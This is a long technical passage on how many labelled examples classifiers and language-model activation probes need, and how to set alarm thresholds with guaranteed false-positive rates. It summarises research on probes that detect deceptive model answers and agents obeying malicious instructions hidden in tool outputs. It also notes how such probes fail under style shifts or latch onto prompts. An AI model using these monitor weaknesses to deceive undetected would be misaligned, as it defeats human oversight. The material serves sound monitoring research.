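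*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) traces the formula to a paper that Šarūnas Raudys published in Russian in 1967, and notes that another author credits unpublished work by Andrey Kolmogorov from the same year. *Small sample size effects in statistical pattern recognition* (Raudys and Jain, 1991) gives practitioners recommendations on the sizes of training and test samples.

### How fast the excess error falls

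When there are many more examples than features, the excess error in the running example is roughly 0.06 × p/n, so doubling the examples halves it. Fukunaga and Hayes (1988), in *Statistical Classifier Design and Evaluation*, found the same pattern for a wider family of classifiers. The expected error is about

e + c/n

where e is the error with unlimited examples and c depends on the classifier and the data. They published this line of work the following year in *Effects of sample size in classifier design* (1989).

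The pattern lets a builder estimate how much a larger sample would help. Fukunaga and Hayes tried this on radar readings of a Camaro and a Dodge van turning on a turntable, with 66 features per reading. A classifier trained on 360 readings of each vehicle had an error of 25.4%, and one trained on 720 had an error of 21.4%. Solving the two equations gives e = 17.4%, the predicted error with unlimited data. For 4,400 readings of each vehicle, the curve predicts an error of about 18.1%. The measured error was 17.2%, close enough to make the forecast useful, given that it used at most a sixth as many readings.

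The constant c depends heavily on how flexible the classifier is. Fukunaga and Hayes compared a linear classifier, which estimates one set of variances and correlations for both classes, with a quadratic one, which estimates a separate set for each. With 64 features, each set contains 2,080 numbers. They used classes for which the best boundary was linear and the Bayes error was 10%, so neither classifier had any model-class error.

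With 64 features and 640 examples per class, the linear classifier's error was 10.9% and the quadratic classifier's was 19.3%. With four features and 40 examples per class, also ten examples per feature, the quadratic classifier's error was only 11.5%. A linear classifier's excess error grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, while a quadratic classifier's grows with the square of that number. A rule of thumb such as "ten examples per feature" can therefore work for a linear classifier and fail badly for a quadratic one.

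For the same reason, ignoring correlations can reduce error. Fisher's linear discriminant is a standard classifier that estimates the correlations between features and corrects for them. The running example has no correlations to correct for. With 100 features and 100 examples per class, the error of Fisher's discriminant would be about 28%, compared with 21% for the nearest-means classifier.

### Features that repeat each other

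The formula assumes independent features, but real features are often correlated. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* (Raudys, 1998) showed that correlation can greatly decrease or increase the number of examples the nearest-means classifier needs. Raudys constructed two problems, each with 100 features and a best possible error of 3%.

In the first problem, every pair of features has a correlation of 0.3, and the classes differ along the direction in which cases vary most. The 100 features then behave almost like a single feature. Five examples per class are enough to reduce the expected error to 3.18%.

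In the second problem, the features have tiny negative correlations, and the classes differ only in a direction where cases hardly vary. Accidental differences in the other 99 directions outweigh the real one. With 200 examples per class, the expected error is 49.7%, hardly better than guessing. With the same number of examples, Fisher's discriminant would have an error of about 5.8% on either problem, because it estimates the correlations and corrects for them.

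The number of examples a detector needs therefore depends on how the classes differ, how the features vary together and which classifier the builder uses, as well as on the number of features.

### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theorists look for sample sizes that are large enough whatever the data look like. Their main measure of a class of rules is the **VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Linear rules on p features have a VC dimension of p + 1.

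Suppose that some rule in a class of VC dimension V makes no errors at all. A learner wants an error of at most ε, and accepts a probability q of failing to reach it because of an unlucky sample. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) quotes two lower bounds from 1989 on the number of examples the learner needs in the worst case. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved the first, for ε up to 1/8 and q up to 1/100, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved the second:

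(V − 1) / (32ε)

((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/q)

The known upper bounds remained higher than this until Steve Hanneke found a new learning algorithm. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) states the settled result, which is that the necessary number is, up to a constant factor,

V/ε + (1/ε) × ln(1/q)

For linear rules on 100 features, with ε = 5% and q = 1%, the two lower bounds are 63 and 88 examples. The formula for the required number of examples, which is known only up to a constant factor, gives about 2,100 before multiplying by that constant.

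Usually no rule in the class is perfect, and ε then means the error above that of the best rule in the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) summarises the results for this setting, where the required sample size grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The learner needs more examples because a single mistake no longer rules out a candidate, as it does when a perfect rule exists. It has to tell small differences between error rates from chance, and the random variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With the same numbers as before, the expression gives about 42,000 examples before multiplying by its constant.

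The nearest-means classifier in the running example needs about 100 examples per class to come within five points of the Bayes error on average. So few are enough because its assumptions about the data happen to be right, whereas the bound has to hold for every possible distribution.

Jain and Raudys compared bounds of this sort with experiments on small neural networks. For a network with two inputs and three hidden units, a bound required 10,523 examples to keep the error below 15%, but in their simulation 80 examples gave an error of 6%. For a network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, the bound required 2,185,606 examples, but another researcher's experiment reached a 5% error with 8,800.

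A worst-case bound thus predicts little about any single task. The upper bound gives the number of examples that would be enough if nothing were known about the data. The lower bound means that with fewer examples, every learning method fails on some distribution, but a builder's own data may be much easier, as in Raudys's problem with five examples per class. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) describes such bounds as the upper envelope of all learning curves.

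*A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) instead analyzes how fast the error falls as the sample size n grows and the distribution stays fixed. When a perfect rule exists, the error can fall in only three ways, depending on the class of rules: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. This is closer to what a builder wants to know, but it describes the long run and gives no error rate for a particular sample, so builders have to measure learning curves to find that.

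### Probes trained on one to ten positive examples

A single layer of a language model often has thousands of activations, which a probe uses as features. With 5,000 independent features, δ = 2 and 100 examples per class, the formula gives an error of 42%. Working probes often have much lower error, so their classes must be further apart or their activations must behave like far fewer independent features.

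In the workshop preprint *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how few examples of the target class a probe can learn from. They had in mind a developer with thousands of records of normal behaviour but only a few confirmed cases of a model misbehaving.

The researchers trained probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B to separate spam from ordinary email in the Enron-Spam collection, and probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark in which pressure from the prompt leads a model to contradict the answer it otherwise gives. For each number of positive examples, they trained one set of probes with an equal number of negatives and another with many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). They repeated the training with ten random shuffles of the data and tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

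The extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce. The table gives the average gain over balanced training for the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron-Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
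| Text-message spam, after training on email | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam, after training on email | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The nearest-means formula suggests why negatives help and why the benefit is limited. With unequal samples, the term 2/n becomes 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Adding unlimited negatives to equal samples removes only the second part, which helps as much as doubling both samples. In the running example with ten positives, this would raise AUROC from 0.72 to 0.78. The gain measured in the experiment was similar, but that may be partly luck, because most of the probes were not nearest-means classifiers.

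Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o mini to write new spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probes, which was roughly as good as doubling the real examples. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, particularly when there were very few real emails. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style, and they found that some of the generated emails were very similar. Probes that compare a case with the average of each class got much worse with many generated emails, which could easily skew the average, while probes that used a sparse set of features kept improving.

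These results show that one way of training is better than another, but not that a probe is good enough to use, so they don't justify the word "reliable" in the title. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because the researchers kept only emails that the language model could already classify correctly when asked. Extra negatives lowered recall on text-message spam, even though the task was still to detect spam. The researchers acknowledge that spam is a relatively simple concept and that success on it does not guarantee success on new and complex forms of misbehaviour. In their discussion, they claim only that it "may be possible" to train useful probes from very few positives.

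### How much depends on the kinds of case

In the preprint *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured learning curves of probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them, with eight random draws at each size, and tested the probes on 14 collections of other conversations.

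To compare the curves, he fitted each one with the formula

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here n is the total number of training conversations, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls its steepness. The **half-gain size** m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half its total improvement.

The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. When the generating models had a detailed description of the test conversations, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction-following, the same cut lowered AUROC by 0.076 to 0.208, depending on which model wrote the data.

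A reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, which may be why instruction-following seems harder to learn. For example, the reply may refuse a harmless request, contradict a document the user supplied, or repeat an earlier answer after the user has changed the subject. When Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, the median half-gain size for all three concepts was only 7 to 11 generated examples, or 9 to 17 real ones.

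The concepts differed in how well training on one kind of example transferred to the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following. With real conversations instead of generated ones, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. In generated data, he attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two concepts to this weaker transfer, and in real data, 66%.

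He offers a rough way to estimate the extra data a concept needs. If it has K kinds of case and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others, multiply the number of examples needed for one kind by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The multiplier is 1 if the kinds transfer perfectly and K if they do not transfer at all, in which case T is 0.5. For generated instruction data, with K = 6 and T = 0.80, the estimate is 3, while the measured multiplier was about 5. Across the test collections, the estimate was usually within a factor of two of the measured value. It can only include kinds that the builder has thought of.

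Adding examples of the wrong kind can make a probe worse. When Llama 3.3 70B generated instruction-following data from a general description, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.78 at 80 examples and then fell to 0.71 at 590.

The small half-gain sizes leave out many of the labelled cases these probes used. Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 additional labelled conversations, from the same sources as the test data, to decide when to stop training each probe. A team with only 22 labelled conversations could not do this. He also acknowledges that three concepts is a small number, and that the half-gain size is uncertain by more than a factor of ten for a third of the fitted curves.

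### Are a few dozen examples enough?

Both preprints offer some evidence that a few dozen well-chosen examples may be enough to train a probe to rank cases well, because language models already represent many concepts clearly and the probe has little left to learn. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that larger models often needed fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven.

Ranking cases well may take fewer examples than catching positives at a low false-positive rate. In the nearest-means example with 100 features, AUROC reaches half of its total gain at about nine examples per class, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate reaches half of its gain at about 56. Half-gain sizes based on AUROC, like Checkervarty's, can therefore be much too low for a monitor that has to keep false positives rare. The concepts that developers most want to monitor may also resemble instruction-following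 in having many kinds of failure with little in common.

The two readings are compatible if they apply to different tasks. When the kinds of case are known and similar, a few dozen examples may well be enough to pick out conversations for a person to read first. Neither preprint shows that so few are enough for a detector that acts on its own at a low false-positive rate, and the formula is a reason to doubt it.

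### Shortcuts that separate a small sample perfectly

Besides learning a noisy version of the right score, a detector can learn a **shortcut**, a feature that separates the classes in the training set but is unrelated to the difference the detector is meant to detect.

In a small training set, a feature unrelated to the class can separate the examples perfectly by chance. If each feature is as random as a coin flip and there are five examples per class, the chance that a given feature splits the ten examples exactly by class is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Among 10,000 independent features, about 20 will do so. With ten examples per class, the chance that even one of the 10,000 does so is about 2%.

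Combinations of features are harder to rule out than single features. A linear rule on p features can fit any labels on up to p + 1 examples, unless the examples line up in a special way, such as three on one line. If a probe reads 5,000 activations and has 100 training examples, some linear rule will separate them perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the probe has learned the right thing.

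More examples remove accidental shortcuts, but not shortcuts caused by how the data was collected. If all the harmful examples come from one source and all the benign ones from another, a detector can learn to recognise the source. Adding ten thousand more examples from the same two sources would not remove that shortcut.

The preprint *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example with much larger samples. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. Each dataset had 2,000 examples, 1,200 of them for training. In the main dataset, system prompts told the model to answer either truthfully or falsely. The best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on test examples from the same dataset.

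When he had the models answer in other styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot, the probes did much worse, and those on the largest model fell to chance. He then added four of the eight styles to the training data and tested on the other four. AUROC recovered to 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter one. The activations had contained a usable signal, but the original training set was too narrow for the probe to learn it.

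Even the near-perfect scores may come from detecting the deceptive prompt rather than the lie, as Kumar acknowledges. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes flagged these answers as readily as the real lies, with an AUROC of 0.998 or higher for both. The probe from the largest model also had an AUROC of only 0.147 on a dataset based on MASK, so it usually gave honest answers higher scores than dishonest ones. Training on more styles does not settle whether the probes detect the prompt or the lie, because prompts still produced the difference between honest and deceptive answers.

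Builders can remove some shortcuts by collecting training examples in matched pairs. Three of Checkervarty's four test collections for harmful replies pair each user message with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that had learned only to recognise dangerous topics would score no better than chance on them. Training on such pairs would stop a probe from relying on the topic. But pairing removes only the differences that the builder holds constant. If the harmful replies are also longer on average, the probe can still use their length.

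## Setting the threshold from few examples

After learning a good score, a builder still has to choose a threshold, and a small sample can lead to a bad choice. If the score is fixed and the builder wants to limit the false-positive rate, only benign calibration cases matter, because that rate depends only on how benign cases score. This helps when harmful cases are scarce. But a low limit puts the threshold among the highest benign scores, and a small sample contains few of those.

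### How much the true rate varies

If the limit on the false-positive rate is 1% and there are 500 benign calibration cases, the obvious threshold is the fifth-highest score, because five is 1% of 500. Another 500 cases would have a different fifth-highest score, so the detector's true false-positive rate, meaning its rate over all the benign cases it could be given, depends on which 500 were used.

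*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses a standard result about this variation. If the n calibration scores are independent and have no ties, the share of all benign cases that score above the r-th highest calibration score follows a beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1. Its mean is r/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by √r.

With r = 5 and n = 500, the true rate averages 1%, but the middle 95% of calibration sets give rates from 0.3% to 2.0%. With r = 100 and n = 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. Relative precision depends on r, so a builder who wants the same precision at a limit of 0.1% needs 100,000 benign cases.

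Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, ran a simulation with the same two normal curves as the running example. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 benign and 500 harmful cases. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured false-positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Measuring the rate by cross-validation, which averages it over five parts of the data, did no better. A measured rate is about as likely to be too low as too high, so if a threshold only just meets the limit on the sample, its false-positive rate in use has a roughly even chance of exceeding that limit.

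### The order-statistic method

The remedy is to choose a somewhat higher threshold, and the binomial distribution gives the size of the margin. Tong and colleagues call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The user chooses a limit α on the false-positive rate and a tolerance δ, the acceptable probability that the true rate will exceed the limit. The method then has five steps:

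1. Split the benign cases at random into two halves.
2. Train the score on the first half together with all the harmful cases.
3. Score the n benign cases in the second half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank k from 1 to n, calculate the violation rate v(k), given below.
5. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and flag every new case that scores above the k-th lowest calibration score.

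The violation rate is the probability that the threshold at rank k breaks the limit:

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n.

To derive the formula, let t* be the score that exactly a share α of all benign cases exceed. A threshold breaks the limit only if it is below t*. The k-th lowest calibration score is below t* only if at least k of the n calibration scores are. Each calibration score is below t* with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the chance that at least k of them are is the binomial sum above. The argument does not depend on the shape of the benign curve. If some scores are tied, the true probability of a violation can be lower than v(k) but not higher.

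With 500 held-out benign cases and α and δ both set to 5%, the method allows 16 of those cases to score above the threshold, while the obvious rule allows 25. In the simulation, the method kept the true false-positive rate below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets, as intended.

The extra certainty costs recall. The table applies the method to the running example with a limit of 1% and 95% confidence.

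| Held-out benign cases | Calibration scores allowed above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.65% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |
| unlimited | 1% of them | 1% | 37% |

A poor score lowers recall but does not invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee requires calibration cases drawn independently from the same population as future benign cases, so it can fail if that population changes after deployment.

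Someone who cares more about misses can swap the classes and calibrate on harmful cases. Tong and colleagues did this with data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded a new state-led mass killing. Their best classifier could keep the miss rate below about 20%, with 90% confidence, if users accepted a false-positive rate of up to 40%. With half of the 60 cases held out for calibration, no classifier would have been able to guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% at that confidence.

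### The smallest usable sample

That minimum comes from the safest threshold the method can choose, which is the highest calibration score. For k = n, the sum has only one term:

v(n) = (1 − α)^n

This is the chance that all n calibration scores are below t*. If it is greater than δ, every lower rank fails too. Solving (1 − α)^n ≤ δ for n gives the minimum number of held-out cases:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

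For 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 benign cases for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. A builder who uses half of the benign cases for training needs twice as many in total.

A detector calibrated on the minimum number of cases is fragile because its threshold depends only on the highest-scoring case. Suppose one of the 299 cases is a harmful one that a labeller marked benign, and it scores 3.5. The threshold rises to at least 3.5, and recall in the running example falls to 7% or less. A builder who wants to tolerate one such mistake can set the threshold using the second-highest score, but this requires 473 cases. Using the third-highest requires 628.

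The same equation also gives the **rule of three**, the limit of about 3/n mentioned earlier. If a detector flags none of n benign test cases, the highest false-positive rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The rule is slightly too cautious for tiny samples. With ten cases it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. If the detector flags one benign case, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if it flags two, the limit rises to about 6.3/n.

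The rule also applies to misses. A detector that catches all 20 harmful cases in a test could still plausibly miss 14% of harmful cases in use.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

A builder who has too few examples for the order-statistic method might instead fit a curve to the scores and read the threshold off the curve. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical example where the order-statistic method cannot work. A lung-cancer dataset has 181 patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. To misclassify at most 5% of mesothelioma cases, with 95% confidence, the method needs 59 held-out mesothelioma cases, almost twice as many as the dataset contains.

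Their alternative assumes that the features in each class follow a normal distribution, with the same variances and correlations in both classes. It calculates the threshold from the fitted distribution, so it has no minimum sample size. If a score is normally distributed, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. A builder who estimates the mean and standard deviation from 31 cases can allow for errors in both by setting the threshold about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. This gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of cases will exceed it.

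This works if the scores really are normal. But a small sample has most of its cases in the middle of the distribution, and the threshold depends on the tail. Suppose the benign scores actually follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. This curve looks similar to the normal one in the middle but has heavier tails. Even a builder who knows the mean and variance exactly would then get these rates:

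| False-positive rate promised by the normal curve | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.52% |
| 0.01% | 0.24% |

At a limit of 5%, the fitted threshold is slightly too cautious. At 0.1%, the actual rate is five times the limit, and at 0.01% it is 24 times the limit. The error is worst at the low limits, where the order-statistic method needs the most data and fitting a curve is most attractive.

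A small sample is also unlikely to reveal the problem. Among 300 benign cases, the number above the 0.1% threshold would average 0.3 if the scores were normal and 1.6 if they followed the t distribution. Even with the t distribution, there is a 21% chance of seeing none. More calibration data doesn't help if the threshold is still set using the normal curve, because better estimates of the mean and variance lead to the same wrong threshold.

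### Conformal calibration

Another way to manage with fewer cases is to accept a weaker guarantee. Conformal calibration ranks each new case against the n benign calibration cases and gives it a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the new case if p is at most α. If the case is benign and comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that the detector flags it is at most α.

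This chance is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the limit is 1%. The detector flags a new case only if its score is higher than all 99 calibration scores, so the expected false-positive rate is exactly 1% when there are no ties. But the true rate exceeds 2% whenever all 99 calibration cases fall in the lower 98% of benign scores, which happens with probability 0.98^99, or 13.5%. The true rate exceeds 3% in about 5% of calibration sets.

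The weaker guarantee needs about a third as many cases.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Minimum for a guarantee on average | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Both methods use one of the calibration scores as the threshold and differ only in which one. With 2,000 benign cases and a 1% limit, conformal calibration uses the 20th-highest score and the order-statistic method uses the 13th-highest. With the conformal threshold, the true rate exceeds 1% in about 47% of calibration sets but seldom exceeds 1.5%.

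An organisation that recalibrates often can rely on the average, since high and low rates will roughly cancel out over time. One that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year depends on a single calibration, so the order-statistic guarantee suits it better. The choice matters much less with a large calibration set.

### When many cases share the same score

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal calibration on 39,935 public emails. The task was to separate legitimate emails from unwanted ones, of which about 29% were phishing and the rest spam. The paper compared scores from three models. BERT, a small language model, was trained on some of the emails. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which are general-purpose models, were only asked for the probability that each email was phishing.

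The limit was 1%. The researchers set an ordinary threshold on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and a conformal threshold on a separate set of 2,000. They then measured both on 7,991 other emails.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
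| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The scorers differed mainly in how many distinct scores they gave. Claude answered with round numbers such as 0.7 or 0.95, so thousands of emails shared 11 values. Moving the threshold past one of these values adds or removes every email with that score. For Claude, raising the limit from 1% to 5% did not change the conformal threshold, because adding the group with the next lower score would have pushed the rate on the calibration emails past 5%. For GPT-4o, the threshold was the same at every limit tested from 0.1% to 1%.

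Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard methods for turning scores into better probabilities, gave exactly the same error rates as the ordinary threshold for both Claude and GPT-4o. Both methods keep the scores in the same order and cannot separate emails with the same score.

Chance cannot explain why Claude's ordinary threshold had a false-positive rate of 4.0%. At that rate, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should have reached the threshold, but a 1% limit allows only 17. A likelier cause is how the threshold handles ties. If the top 1% of legitimate emails ends in the middle of a tied group, a rule that flags everything at or above that score flags the whole group. The conformal rule counts tied calibration scores against flagging, so it leaves the whole group unflagged. If so, much of the improvement from 4.0% to 0.8% came from placing the cutoff above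 the tied group, which an ordinary threshold could also have done. Bista and colleagues point out that a raw threshold in the same place makes identical decisions, and they don't claim that the scores rank emails any better.

A finer score helps more. Averaging three randomly varying GPT-4o answers per email raised the number of distinct scores to 105. Conformal recall was 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 56.4% for the single fixed answer. Breaking ties at random raised recall further, to 80.0%, with a measured false-positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could get a different verdict on a second run.

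The researchers also tried smaller calibration sets with BERT's scores. The average false-positive rate stayed at 0.6%, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate emails.

### Measured rates for language-model monitors

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applied order-statistic thresholds, with 95% confidence, to probes on language models and measured the false-positive rate and recall on test data. There were four tasks: to detect high-stakes requests, to predict whether the model would refuse a request, to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, and to predict whether an agent would fail at a task in SuiteCRM.

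| Task | Independent benign calibration cases | False-positive rate, 5% limit | Recall, 5% limit | False-positive rate, 10% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| SuiteCRM failures | 23 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The false-positive rate for high-stakes requests was far below the limit because the calibration set was small. With 69 cases, only the highest benign score is a safe enough threshold for a 5% limit, and it gives an average false-positive rate of 1.4%. The refusal monitor had more calibration data, so its false-positive rate could be closer to the limit, but the margin still reduced recall somewhat. A 10% threshold without the margin caught 81% of refusals, but its false-positive rate was 11.4%.

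The monitor for hidden instructions failed in two ways. First, at the 5% limit it caught only 2 of 38 harmful cases, so its score did not separate the harmful cases from the highest-scoring benign ones. Another version of the probe caught none of the 38, although its AUROC on individual attempts was 0.92. Second, at the 10% limit the monitor flagged 14 of 75 benign cases (19%). If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance of flagging that many would have been 0.17%. The two sets used different user tasks, and the benign scores evidently differed between them, which no calculation on the calibration set alone could have revealed.

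The SuiteCRM monitor abstained because a 5% limit requires 59 independent benign cases and a 10% limit requires 29, and there were only 23. The number of rows in such a dataset can overstate the number of independent cases, because one task produces many similar rows. The SuiteCRM test data had 2,237 rows but only 28 independent benign task templates.

Abstaining here means the monitor has no threshold and flags nothing, so its measured false-positive rate is 0%. The paper rightly does not count this as a success.

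### Leaving individual cases undecided

A detector can also abstain on individual cases. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) uses two thresholds. The detector calls a case benign if its score is at or below the lower threshold, harmful if it is above the upper one, and undecided otherwise. Someone else can examine the undecided cases.

Leaving some cases undecided can limit both kinds of error when the classes overlap too much for a single threshold to do so. In the running example, the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 31.7%, so no detector that decides every case can keep both below 10%. If the detector leaves scores between 0.6 and 1.4 undecided, it decides 80.6% of the cases in each class and gets 10% of those wrong.

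The two limits apply only to error rates among decided cases, which Rava and Gang call selective error rates. The selective false-positive rate is the share of decided benign cases that the detector calls harmful. A detector can therefore have a low selective rate and still leave many cases undecided. At 1% prevalence, the two thresholds above would leave about 19,400 of every 100,000 cases for someone else to decide. Precision would still be low because harmful cases are rare, with only 8% of the flags correct.

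The builder must estimate both thresholds from labelled cases of both classes. For every pair of thresholds, the method counts the decisions and errors in each class. It accepts a pair only if the counts are strong evidence that both selective rates are below their limits. From the accepted pairs, it takes the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold, so that it decides as many cases as possible. If these thresholds cross, a single threshold is enough. The guarantee covers all pairs at once, so searching them does not weaken it.

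Rava and Gang tested the method on two normal curves the same distance apart as in the running example, with limits of 10% and 500 calibration cases per class. It left 42.2% of cases undecided on average, compared with 19.4% for someone who knows the curves. Most of the additional 23 points come from making it very likely that both true error rates stay within their limits. Across all the distances they tried, at least one true error rate exceeded its limit in no more than 0.5% of repetitions. An alternative method that only required the measured rates to meet the limits left fewer cases undecided but exceeded a limit in 50% to 77% of repetitions, much as the obvious single threshold did in the earlier simulation.

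To keep the total risk of breaking either limit at 5%, the method allows each class a risk of η = 1 − √0.95, or about 2.5%. Each class must have at least log η / log(1 − α) calibration cases, where α is its error limit. This is 72 per class for limits of 5% and 366 per class for limits of 1%. If either class has fewer, the detector leaves every case undecided. This requirement is much harder to meet than the one for a false-positive limit alone, because it also applies to harmful cases.

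The detector can leave many cases undecided even when the calibration set meets the minimum. Rava and Gang also tried the method on records of 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether each would reoffend within two years. They used 4,000 people for calibration, far more than the minimum. With both limits at 30%, the detector left 35.5% of people undecided on average. At 25% it left 64.0% undecided, and at 20% it left 95.8%.

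## Goodhart's law: why the best-looking detector disappoints

Builders usually try several sets of features, kinds of classifier and thresholds, then keep the combination that does best on their labelled cases. That combination usually does worse in use than it did on those cases, even when the new cases are of the same kind. A common explanation is Goodhart's law.

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that an observed pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version covers how the measure fails, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their terms, the goal is what someone wants, and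 the proxy is the number that stands in for it.

- **Regressional:** choosing a high proxy also chooses a large error in the proxy. A team picks the detector with the highest test accuracy, which is partly the luckiest one.
- **Extremal:** strong selection reaches values where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A normal curve that fits most benign scores gives the wrong threshold far out in the tail.
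- **Causal:** the person using the proxy acts on the situation and breaks the link. A hospital treats everyone with a high risk score early, so the score stops predicting who falls ill.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the proxy. Spammers reword their messages until the filter lets them through.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional mechanism the most fundamental, because it occurs with any inexact measure. It occurs even when the world doesn't change and no opponent exploits the measure.

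### Choosing the maximum also chooses luck

A detector's true accuracy is its accuracy over all the cases it could meet. A test on a sample gives

measured accuracy = true accuracy + sampling noise

If the true accuracy is a and the test has n independent cases, the noise has mean zero and standard deviation √(a(1 − a)/n). With a true accuracy of 80% and 100 cases, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points.

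Now suppose a team has 20 detectors, all 80% accurate, and tests each on its own 100 cases. No single measurement is biased, but the team looks only at the highest. The highest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages some number m, which is 1.16 for five draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The best detector's measured accuracy is therefore about

a + m × √(a(1 − a)/n)

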